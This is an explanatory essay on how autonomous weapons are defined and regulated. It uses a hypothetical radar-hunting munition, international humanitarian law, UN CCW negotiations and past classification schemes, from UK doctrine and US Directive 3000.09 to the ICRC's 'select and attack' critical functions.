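# Autonomy in the Critical Functions of Weapons and Its Lessons for AI Agents

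## What an autonomous weapon does and which law applies to it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect people in armed conflict and strengthen the law of war, defines such weapons by those two functions. Government experts meeting in Geneva in September 2026 settled on three functions, "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The lawyer Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

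Weapons of this kind are already in service, and some are old. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists mines, certain drones that circle before they strike, close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and active protection systems that defend vehicles in a similar way. None of them needs artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, makes the same point about landmines. It adds that the political debate is mainly about machine learning, because it could let such weapons operate in open, changing surroundings and target individual people. For now, according to the ICRC, armed forces generally use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and almost always have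 a person supervising who can intervene. Mines are the exception, and they have caused severe harm to civilians.

### An attack, step by step

Blanchard and Bruun condense several published military doctrines into four phases of an attack: commanders set objectives, staffs draw up targets and choose the means, a unit carries out the mission, and someone assesses the result. An autonomous weapon operates only in the third phase, but the decision to use force may have been made in either of the first two.

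A hypothetical weapon illustrates that third phase. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. An army wants to use it against the mobile radars that guide the enemy's air defences.

During planning, officers decide what they want destroyed and why, estimate the likely harm to civilians, and choose this munition. They also limit it to a search area ten kilometres square, forty minutes in the air, and a target profile. The target profile is the general description that sensor readings must match before a strike, in this case the radar's emissions and the outline of the truck that carries it. A crew then launches the munition, which navigates to the search area and circles while scanning the ground with its sensors.

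Identification means recognising something as a possible target because a signal fits the profile. Selection means choosing which candidate to hit, a separate decision when, for example, two radars and a decoy all fit the profile. Engagement is the use of force, here the dive and the explosion. Abort, listed last in the table below, is more a power to call off the strike than a step in it. Somebody may or may not have that power from launch until the final seconds.

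The table sets out five versions of the munition. The bold cell marks the only difference from the version to its left.

| Step | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | human | human | human | human | human |
| Launch | human | human | human | human | human |
| Navigation | human | **machine** | machine | machine | machine |
| Search | machine | machine | machine | machine | machine |
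| Identification | machine | machine | machine | machine | machine |
| Selection | human | human | **machine** | machine | machine |
| Engagement | human | human | human | **machine** | machine |
| Abort | human | human | human | human | **machine** |

In version 1 an operator steers the drone over a video link. In version 2 an autopilot flies it, but the operator still picks the radar and orders the strike. Version 2 is not an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition, which excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a target defined beforehand.

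In version 3, the software selects one of the two radars and asks the operator to approve. A human still gives the order to fire, but the operator now only accepts or refuses the software's proposal. How much this approval matters depends on factors not in the table, such as how many seconds the operator has and how clear the picture is.

Version 4 removes the approval step. The operator watches and can call off the dive, but otherwise the strike goes ahead. This change alone makes the munition an autonomous weapon system. The airframe, warhead and sensors could be identical to those of version 3, with one setting changed, and the ICRC notes that some existing weapons have modes that work this way. Because the same drone can be autonomous in one mode and not in another, a single label for the whole weapon describes it poorly.

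In version 5 the radio link is gone, perhaps because the enemy jams it, so only the software can break off a dive, which it does when the match to the profile weakens. If a bus stops beside the radar, the operator of version 4 can still prevent the strike, but the operator of version 5 can't, even though many people would call both versions "fully autonomous". Labeling the first three versions "semi-autonomous" and the other two "fully autonomous" would capture only one of the four changes between versions.

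Counting the functions a machine performs is no better a way to identify an autonomous weapon. A landmine does not navigate or search, so it would score very low, but the ICRC treats a victim-activated mine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. A person's presence or touch sets it off, with no one else intervening.

The table has a weakness of its own, which is that "human" can mean very little. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the organisation's law and policy blog, the researcher Merel Ekelhof follows the pilot of an F-16 through a routine mission against a military compound, at night, in cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian damage, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. Military doctrine then divides the mission into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting,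 engaging and assessing:

- Finding the compound means flying to coordinates that somebody has already programmed.
- Fixing it would normally mean confirming by sensor that it is the right target, but in this weather the pilot will typically not see it and relies on checks made by others.
- Tracking a building takes no effort.
- The targeting questions, legal ones included, went to intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander before take-off.
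- To engage, the pilot presses a switch at about the moment a computer suggests, and a satellite-guided bomb steers itself to the coordinates.
- The assessment afterwards may need other sources, because the pilot could not see the result.

Nobody would call this an autonomous weapon, but the person who releases the bomb gathers no intelligence and makes no legal analysis. Ekelhof concludes that control over an attack is spread across many people at many moments. On this view, it may be better to ask whether the military organisation controls its critical targeting decisions than whether the operator controls the weapon. That is a fair warning against focusing only on the moment of release. But the F-16 still differs from version 4, because somebody in the chain chose that particular compound, and nobody chooses the particular radar that version 4 destroys.

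### The duties in attack and who bears them

The ordinary rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, apply to autonomous weapons. IHL has no general set of rules written for them. The three duties that matter most appear in both customary law and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Some objects, such as tanks and military radars, are generally military objectives by their nature. A truck or a hotel becomes a military objective only through its use, purpose or location, and only while it contributes effectively to military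 action and its destruction offers a definite advantage.

Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has to forecast the harm and the advantage beforehand, from what is reasonably foreseeable.

Attackers must take precautions to protect civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

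These duties fall on people and on the states and armed groups they act for. Additional Protocol I expressly addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Digital Watch's record of the UN talks, governments agreed in 2019 that states, parties to conflicts and individuals remain responsible at all times. A chair's summary of the following round proposed adding that the law binds them and "not machines". A cell marked "machine" in the table therefore doesn't transfer a duty to the munition, and in version 4 only the people who use the software can obey or break the law.

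The versions in the table do differ in when those people have to make their judgement. In version 1 the operator considers one vehicle and then strikes it. In version 4 the last human decision comes at activation, which for this munition is the launch, before anyone knows which vehicle will trigger the strike, or where or when. States and lawyers disagree about whether the "attack" begins at that moment or only when the sensors find a match. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because only humans can make the legal assessment and they have no part in selecting or engaging targets after that. It also points to a CCW protocol on mines, which applies several attack rules from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

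On that reading, a commander who launches version 4 must be satisfied in advance that every strike it could make, anywhere in the search area and at any point in the forty minutes, would be lawful. This looks manageable for a radar in empty desert, but it may be impossible in a city, because civilians move and the forecast becomes outdated.

The target profile matters as much as the place. If the planners replaced the radar profile with one that fits the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over, no cell of the table would change, but the legal position would be far worse, because the ICRC sees a high risk that similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians would trigger the strike. The abort row also matters legally, because when both versions would do the job, the duty of precaution may in some circumstances require a commander to choose version 4, which a human can stop, over version 5.

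Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires part of this scrutiny before a weapon reaches the troops. When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use, and so must know both what it can do and how the armed forces intend to use it. A modification that changes the weapon's function needs a new review. The ICRC applies this to software that keeps learning, if the learning affects how the system selects or engages targets. By the same logic, an update that turned version 3 into version 4 would need its own review unless the first review had covered that mode.

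It can be hard to tell what counts as a weapon. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that the 2026 formula refers to weapons and technological components operating together. Even a sensor that might feed data to such a combination could then need an Article 36 review, and it is unclear whether governments intended that. The ICRC supports rigorous reviews but does not think they can replace agreed international limits, because states differ over what existing law already requires.

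### Where governments argue about it

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty made up of a framework and, so far, five protocols on particular types of weapon. It has 128 parties. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat chairing the talks, stressed in his briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the parties include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties.

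After three years of informal meetings, the treaty's parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016 to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the term used in the UN talks. The group began work in 2017 and, despite its name, consists mostly of national delegations. States outside the treaty, international organisations, campaign groups and the ICRC may attend as observers. The ICRC can argue for a definition but cannot adopt or block one.

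The parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explains in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The GGE's 2020 round, for instance, ended without a substantive report. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes a more recent case, the CCW conference of November 2026. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By the last morning the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, sees the outcome as a failure of consensus decision-making. In den Bosch had earlier defended the method, arguing that a quick agreement with little support among the militarily significant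 states would be worth less than a slow one that includes them. Vague wording in a CCW text often marks a point on which governments could not agree.

Before these governments can forbid or restrict anything, they have to decide whether to regulate autonomy as a property of a machine or of particular functions in use. A rule about machines suits ministries and exporters, who deal in objects they can count. The five versions of the munition support a rule about functions, because the change that mattered most was invisible from outside.

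Classifying weapons by function alone may still be too coarse. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) compares two systems that both select and engage targets without a human. One shoots down incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at their source. Careful design and continued supervision could provide enough human control for the first. The second requires an understanding of the situation at the source of the fire and a legal judgement before any force is used. People who write rules for general-purpose AI agents, which act through tools such as browsers, code, email and payments, also have to choose between regulating the machine and regulating its functions. Their choice is harder because an agent has no function that obviously matters most, as the use of force does in a weapon.

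## Until 2013: classifying the whole weapon

Before the ICRC began to focus on weapons' functions in 2014, engineers, armed forces and campaigners had several ways of classifying weapons by autonomy. Most of these methods gave the whole weapon a single label. Two weapons then in service are a fair test of those labels.

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the gun's radar finds an object, its computer assesses whether the object is a threat, and the gun fires, all within seconds. The crew turns this mode on and can turn it off, or can choose to give the final order to fire themselves. The Reaper is an armed aircraft with nobody aboard. A crew on the ground, sometimes thousands of miles away, flies it by satellite link, studies the video, picks the target and releases the weapon, while software handles some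 of the routine flying. A useful classification scheme ought to separate the two weapons, because only Phalanx can fire without a person deciding that it should.

### Numbered levels of automation

The oldest scheme came from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did.

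The scale works quite well for the gun. Phalanx in automatic mode is at level 6 if the crew has time to stop a particular burst, and at level 7 if the crew only learns of it as the gun fires. Some later schemes lost this distinction. The Reaper is harder to place because its target selection belongs near the bottom of the scale, while an autopilot following a programmed route belongs near level 7. An average of the two would describe neither. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this problem by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Engineers therefore had a version of the functional approach well before diplomats did.

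Studies for the Pentagon nevertheless kept producing ladders of autonomy for whole vehicles. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed many of those studies and recommended that the department abandon levels altogether. The task force called levels "counter-productive" because they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that designers could build a vehicle to stay on one step for a whole mission. The task force pointed out that, in practice, some functions may need a human while the computer handles others, so a system can be at several levels at once. The Reaper on autopilot is an example.

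The task force wanted designers to write down which cognitive functions the human performs and which the computer performs, instead of using levels. The division could change between phases of a mission and differ between ranks. For a drone, one person steers the aircraft and points the sensors, a section leader plans the mission and coordinates several aircraft, and a commander judges the wider situation. Software might take over part of any of these jobs. Designers would also have to state the trade-offs of each choice. For example, a computer tuned for the best result in expected conditions tends to be brittle in unexpected ones.

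The Defense Science Board thought the armed forces were using too little autonomy, partly because the word made people imagine computers "making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action". Splitting autonomy into functions made it less alarming as well as easier to design. The task force described autonomy as a continuum, and its advice to designers did not have to identify the point at which a weapon becomes unacceptable. A government that wants to prohibit or restrict such weapons has to choose which functions matter and decide how much autonomy to allow in them.

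### The British threshold

*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note from March 2011, sets an extremely high threshold for calling a system autonomous. An automated system is "programmed to logically follow a pre-defined set of rules", so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It can use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control", although people may still oversee it.

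Intent here means the purpose behind an order. A commander might tell a pilot to keep a road open for a convoy, and the pilot would work out what threatens the road and when the order no longer makes sense. An autonomous aircraft in the British sense would have to do the same. The ministry acknowledged that such machines would "in effect, be self-aware" and would match a human's grasp of the situation. No unmanned aircraft in service or in development met this definition, and a system that followed rules, however complicated, counted only as automated.

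On these terms the Reaper is partially automated, because software performs some functions and a crew oversees most of the mission. The ministry listed Phalanx among the "fully automated" weapons already in service and defended their use, arguing that a person has no time to start the response to incoming fire. The British terms therefore do distinguish the gun from the drone, but neither counts as autonomous.

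The UK Ministry of Defence had reasons to define "autonomous" strictly. Companies were calling all sorts of products autonomous, and the ministry wanted a word for machines that raised new moral and legal problems. It also cared about predictability, because it held the last person to authorise an action legally responsible, and that person has to know what the system will do next. But the ministry acknowledged in the same note that predictability is likely to fall as missions and surroundings become more complex. A commander could know every rule in the radar-hunting munition described in the previous section and still not know which truck it would encounter.

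The larger problem is that the threshold missed some weapons that attack without human approval. The ministry imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then decides whether to attack. It observed that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor readings, without asking anyone, would be "only a small technical step". Much the same step takes the munition from version 3 to version 4 and makes it an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. In British terms, the aircraft is automated both before and after the step, provided it still only follows rules.

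The campaign group Article 36 made this complaint when a later British paper kept the requirement that an autonomous system understand intent. Its paper *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* argued that Britain's commitment not to develop lethal autonomous weapon systems was worth little, because the definition covered only machines that nobody could yet build. The definition left out weapons close to development, in which computers would repeatedly choose targets. That objection seems right, because a state can keep a promise about self-aware machines indefinitely without changing anything it buys.

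The 2011 note did contain the basis for a better test. The ministry advised anyone describing an aircraft as partially automated to specify which functions were automated, and gave examples ranging from take-off to target recognition. It also said it did not intend to develop systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". That statement concerns what people do, so an observer could check it without deciding what a machine understands. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* later replaced the note, and the ministry has since withdrawn that publication as well.

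### In, on and out of the loop

Campaigners needed a definition for a different purpose. With the Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) report, the organisation and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". They divided robotic weapons by how far humans take part:

- Human in the loop: robots that need a human command before they can "select targets and deliver force".
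- Human on the loop: robots that do both "under the oversight of a human operator", who can override them.
- Human out of the loop: robots that can do both "without any human input or interaction".

The Reaper is an in-the-loop weapon, and Phalanx is an on-the-loop weapon when it runs in automatic mode with a sailor watching. The terms are easy to picture and direct attention to the person. They also refer to selecting targets and using force, which the British definition of autonomy does not mention.

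The word "loop" is vague, however. A year earlier, UK Ministry of Defence doctrine had used "on the loop" for a pilot who monitors an aircraft's automated flight instead of steering it. In that sense, a Reaper crew is on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing. Even for firing alone, "in the loop" covers both an operator who finds and studies a target and one who approves the software's choice in a few seconds, so versions 1 and 3 of the munition get the same label.

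Human Rights Watch saw a similar problem with supervision, so its definition of a "fully autonomous weapon" includes on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported lethal autonomous robots but wrote that oversight would not work if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Including these weapons was sensible, because a supervisor who has no time to press the stop button cannot prevent an attack. But the report's definition does not specify how much time or information a supervisor must have, or how many weapons one person may supervise, and the scope of the proposed ban depends on these limits.

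Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun, is hard to classify because the label "fully autonomous" was based on how much the human does, not what the weapon shoots at. Human Rights Watch held that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and counted automatic defences against incoming munitions as precursors. Yet the crew of a ship under missile attack may have no realistic chance to judge a single burst. If that makes their supervision too limited, fully autonomous weapons had already been in service for decades, and the proposed ban would cover them. But the report's main legal argument, that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, hardly applies to a gun shooting at missiles over open water, which seldom has to make that distinction.

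### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. No country had previously announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted a ban, and Gubrud (2012), in a post for the group titled *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read the directive at first glance as a cold rejection of that demand. The directive set a presumption that the United States would develop and use such weapons, under guidelines.

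The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous system designed to let human operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

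Under these definitions, Phalanx in automatic mode is a human-supervised autonomous weapon, so the autonomous category included existing weapons from the start. The United States said in a 2024 submission to the UN that its military had surveyed its own practice and written the definition to describe weapons like Phalanx and Aegis, a naval air-defence system. The Reaper is semi-autonomous because a human selects each target. In a separate clause, the department required designers to ensure that if the radio link was lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had chosen.

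"Select and engage" are the two functions that the ICRC would later call critical, so the functional idea was not the ICRC's alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the main feature of the American definition is the operator's role in those two decisions, not the weapon's technical sophistication. A simple weapon can therefore be autonomous under the directive, while a very sophisticated one can be semi-autonomous. The British approach is the opposite.

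Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank targets that the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the munition to its target. Only the decision to select has to stay with a human. The department defined selection as deciding that force should be used against one particular target or a "specific group of targets", which is narrower than the everyday sense of picking one candidate out of several. When version 3 of the munition picks a radar, it needs the operator's approval, so the pick counts as a proposal and the approval as the selection. Version 3 is therefore semi-autonomous, even if the approval is hurried, and version 4 is autonomous. The ICRC's definition draws the line in the same place.

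The definitions also leave open how specific a "specific target group" must be. A commander who selects three particular tanks has clearly selected a group, but one who selects "enemy armour in this valley" has come much closer to writing a target profile.

The classification of some missiles depends on the crew's tactics. A "fire and forget" missile may lock on to a target only after launch. The department treated such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew used procedures that maximized the chance that the seeker would find only targets the operator had selected when it switched on. The same missile did not meet this condition if the crew fired it at a stretch of sea merely hoping that enemy ships were there.

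The US Department of Defense also looked at what the weapon would be used for, which the loop categories had not done. Three kinds of use could go through ordinary procurement:

- Semi-autonomous weapons could apply lethal or non-lethal force.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons could defend bases and vehicles with people in them against attacks too fast or too numerous for a manual response, but could not select humans as targets.
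- Autonomous weapons could use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve anything else before formal development and again before fielding. The exception for defence covered Phalanx on a crewed warship, but the same gun performing the same functions on an unmanned vessel would have needed their approval.

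These rules were not a ban, and the deputy secretary could waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in an urgent military need. The directive also excluded some classes of system, including mines, cyberspace systems and munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire. Because of the laser exclusion, the classification of the Reaper drone depends on whether "the weapon" means the aircraft or its missile. The aircraft is a semi-autonomous weapon system, but a missile that follows the crew's laser to the target is, taken alone, outside the directive.

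### One gun, two modes

The labels so far are for Phalanx in automatic mode. If the crew keeps the final order to fire, the label changes under every scheme, even though the gun is the same.

| Scheme | Phalanx, automatic mode | Phalanx, crew orders each firing | Reaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of automation | 6 or 7 | 5 | low for choosing targets, higher for flying |
| British doctrine, 2011 | fully automated | partially automated | partially automated |
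| The loop | on the loop, or "fully autonomous" if supervision is too limited | in the loop | in the loop |
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 | human-supervised autonomous | semi-autonomous | semi-autonomous |

As with the munition, the label depends on the mode. This matters much more to an official who has to approve a purchase, or a diplomat who has to say whether a treaty covers a product, than to an officer on the ship, who can see which mode is on.

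The wording of the 2012 directive made it harder to classify a weapon as a whole. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets alone, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only targets a human has selected. A munition with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous setting could meet the first definition because of its capability and the second because of its planned use.

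The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the directive that January, closes most of this gap. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes now count as autonomous for the senior review, and a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. An army could therefore buy version 3 of the munition through ordinary procurement, but would need senior approval for the same munition with version 4 as a setting. Turning an existing non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires review, as does a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment that goes beyond what the reviewers approved.

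The department thus continued to classify each weapon as a whole, based on its most autonomous mode. This rule is reasonable for procurement, because officials buy the whole weapon and cannot know which mode a crew will choose years later. It is less useful to a commander, because Phalanx is still classified as an autonomous weapon even when its crew orders every shot.

Other changes were smaller. The exceptions for defence now cover operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vessels and vehicles from material targets, so the gun on the unmanned ship would no longer need senior approval. The 2012 text limited only the time in which a weapon must complete its engagements, and the US Department of Defense added a limit on geographic area. The "select and engage" wording barely changed. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, published an annotated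 copy of the update, the first major one in ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the department had revised the policy without radically changing it, and that it remained an inadequate response to the dangers.

The 2023 text is still the basis of American policy and the American position in Geneva, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes. The text's definitions are again in dispute inside the United States. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating them rather than overhauling them.

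## 2014 to 2016: the Red Cross names the critical functions

The ICRC also began by labeling whole weapons. Its 2011 report on contemporary armed conflict called a weapon "automated" if, once deployed, it could detect a particular type of object and fire on it without help. An "autonomous" weapon had to be able to "learn or adapt its functioning in response to changing circumstances", and a truly autonomous one would need artificial intelligence capable of applying IHL. By these definitions, Phalanx and version 4 of the radar-hunting munition were only automated. They would have been classified in much the same way under British doctrine of the same year.

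In March 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought 21 states and 13 independent experts, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists, to Geneva for three days. Its staff wrote a background paper for the meeting, which appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, according to the summary that the ICRC (2014) published that May. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, so the summary mostly reports what people said without naming them.

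### Four functions, then two

The background paper objected to placing weapons on a line from remote-controlled through automated to autonomous. Like the Defense Science Board two years earlier, it pointed out that one weapon can sit at several points on that line at once. The ICRC staff went further than the Board and picked out the functions that mattered for law and ethics. They tentatively suggested that "it may be useful to focus on autonomy in critical functions" instead of autonomy in the weapon overall.

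The ICRC also compared the definitions then in circulation, including its own and those of the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch. All of them covered weapons that select and attack targets independently and excluded weapons that do so only under remote control. The supposed difference between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons was how much freedom a weapon had in choosing among targets. The critical functions therefore partly described what rival definitions already had in common.

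For the meeting, the ICRC listed these functions as "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". Acquiring a target means finding an object and recognising it as a possible target, and tracking it means following it as it moves. The wording had not yet settled, and in May 2014 Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC spoke of "identifying and attacking targets", which leaves out two of the four functions.

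The list of four functions also does not specify how many a machine must perform to count as autonomous. The ICRC did not consider the Reaper drone autonomous in a critical function, because a person still chooses the target and fires. Somebody could argue otherwise, because software that keeps a moving truck in the centre of the Reaper's video is tracking a target.

Two years later, the ICRC (2016) used a tighter definition in a paper for governments. It defined an autonomous weapon system as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. "Select" covers "search for or detect, identify, track, select", and "attack" covers "use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy". Acquiring and tracking are now parts of selecting, which leaves two functions, and the weapon has to be capable of both.

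This makes the definition easier to apply. For the radar-hunting munition, the search, identification and selection rows all fall under "select", and the engagement row falls under "attack". The software only selects in version 3, but it both selects and attacks in version 4.

The US Department of Defense reaches the same result by different reasoning. It treats the operator's approval in version 3 as the selection, whereas the ICRC would say that the machine has already selected the target and the person still decides whether to attack. Two governments could therefore both agree to the phrase "select and attack" but mean different divisions of labour between person and machine.

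Another weakness in the ICRC's wording is that it uses "select" to explain "select". The word can broadly mean everything that leads up to the shot, or narrowly mean picking one candidate out of several. A missile that flies to a patch of sea and homes in on the only ship there has searched, identified and tracked, so it has selected a target in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. The choice of sense therefore affects how many existing missiles count as autonomous.

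### Why navigation stayed out

Software took over much of the flying of aircraft long before autonomous weapons became a concern. One speaker at the 2014 meeting classed navigation and sensor control as "non-critical functions" and observed that much of the work on autonomy had gone into them. If automated flight were enough to make a weapon autonomous, most armed drones would qualify, as would version 2 of the munition, even though a person chooses every target and orders every strike.

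In *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, a statement to the second meeting of the GGE in April 2018, the ICRC said that governments should concentrate on the functions most relevant to legal obligations and ethical concerns, and that autonomy in movement or navigation "would not in our view be relevant to the discussions".

A speaker at the ICRC's next expert meeting, in March 2016, described a case that tests this view. A ground robot has strict limits on what it may attack but can choose any route, and it damages a village by driving through it on the way to a lawful target. The robot has not attacked the village, and a driverless supply truck could have done the same damage, so this looks like a vehicle safety problem that designers can handle by limiting the robot's route.

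Calling navigation irrelevant to the discussions was too strong. It plays no part in deciding whether a weapon is autonomous, but it can greatly affect how hard an autonomous weapon is to use lawfully. A weapon that travels will meet situations that nobody foresaw when they launched it, and the ICRC itself listed movement in space among the factors that affect whether an autonomous weapon can comply with IHL.

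### The argument for following the functions

The ICRC did not set out its case as a formal argument, but its papers from these years support the following reconstruction:

1. IHL's rules on attacks bind the people who plan, decide upon and carry them out, and the ethical worry is that people will give up decisions to kill and destroy. Both the law and the worry attach to the decision to use force.
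2. In a weapon, the decision to use force against a particular target lies in the functions of selecting and attacking.
3. A weapon that performs these functions without a person raises the same legal and ethical questions whether its technology is crude or sophisticated.
4. Therefore, talks about autonomous weapons should cover every weapon that performs these functions without human intervention, and should leave out the rest.

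Hardly anyone disputes that the law binds people. The ethical half rests partly on the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Neil Davison of the ICRC discussed this link in a 2017 essay collection from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. He also warned that a commander who launches a weapon to search a wide area for a long time, with no communication, may be unable to make the judgements the law requires.

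Speakers at the expert meeting of March 2016 supported the claim about sophistication. In a talk included in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency pointed out that people tend to call a familiar technology "automatic" and a new one "autonomous". The aerial torpedoes of the First World War flew without outside control after launch. All three speakers in Hagström's session agreed that no clear line separates automated from autonomous weapons.

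The ICRC named three questions that apply to any weapon that selects and attacks targets, even a simple gun. Can the weapon do so in a way that respects IHL in the circumstances where its users intend to use it? If it appears to violate the law, can anyone hold a person or a state responsible? And is it ethically acceptable for the weapon to select and attack targets? The answers may well change with sophistication, because a weapon that learns or sets its own goals is harder to predict.

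The step most open to attack is placing the decision in the two critical functions, and Alan Schuller, a lieutenant colonel teaching at the US Naval War College, challenged it at the 2016 meeting. He argued that if a commander gives a machine a narrowly defined target, and the machine precisely identifies and strikes it, the commander selected that target, even if nobody intervened after launch. Schuller wanted governments to stop trying to describe autonomous weapons as a category and instead look for combinations of delegated tasks that hand the decision to kill to a machine. His test was whether people can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. If they can, they remain in control of compliance, however long before the strike they made their decision. Otherwise, the weapon is potentially "unlawfully autonomous".

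This is a good argument against using "select and attack" to pick out unlawful weapons. Version 4 of the munition performs the same functions over a desert as over a city, where lawful use is far harder. It is a weaker argument against using the phrase to decide which weapons to examine. Where a person approves each strike, that person can catch at least some of the mistakes planners failed to foresee. Where nobody does, avoiding those mistakes depends entirely on prediction, so Schuller's test matters most for the weapons the ICRC's definition covers.

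The ICRC also accepted that people exercise control before a weapon starts searching for targets, when they design it, program it and decide to activate it. It did not settle whether control at those stages can make up for having little or none at the moment of attack. Its 2021 definition put more weight on what the user knows about the target.

### Scope first, prohibitions later

The ICRC used its definition to identify which weapons to discuss. At the 2016 meeting it explained that it was not using the definition to develop new law or establish a prohibition. Davison likewise wrote in the UNODA collection that the definition was not meant to prejudge how much autonomy is lawful.

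Working in this order lets diplomats look at the evidence before they decide what to ban. If they begin by defining only the weapons they want to ban, they are also likely to describe something that nobody has built. This had already caused confusion in March 2014, when participants discussed the military usefulness of autonomous weapons. Some had in mind "fully autonomous" machines that did not exist, while others meant guns already in service, so their estimates differed largely because they were judging different weapons. The ICRC added in its 2018 statement that governments that ignored current technology could overlook small steps in autonomy that called for a response.

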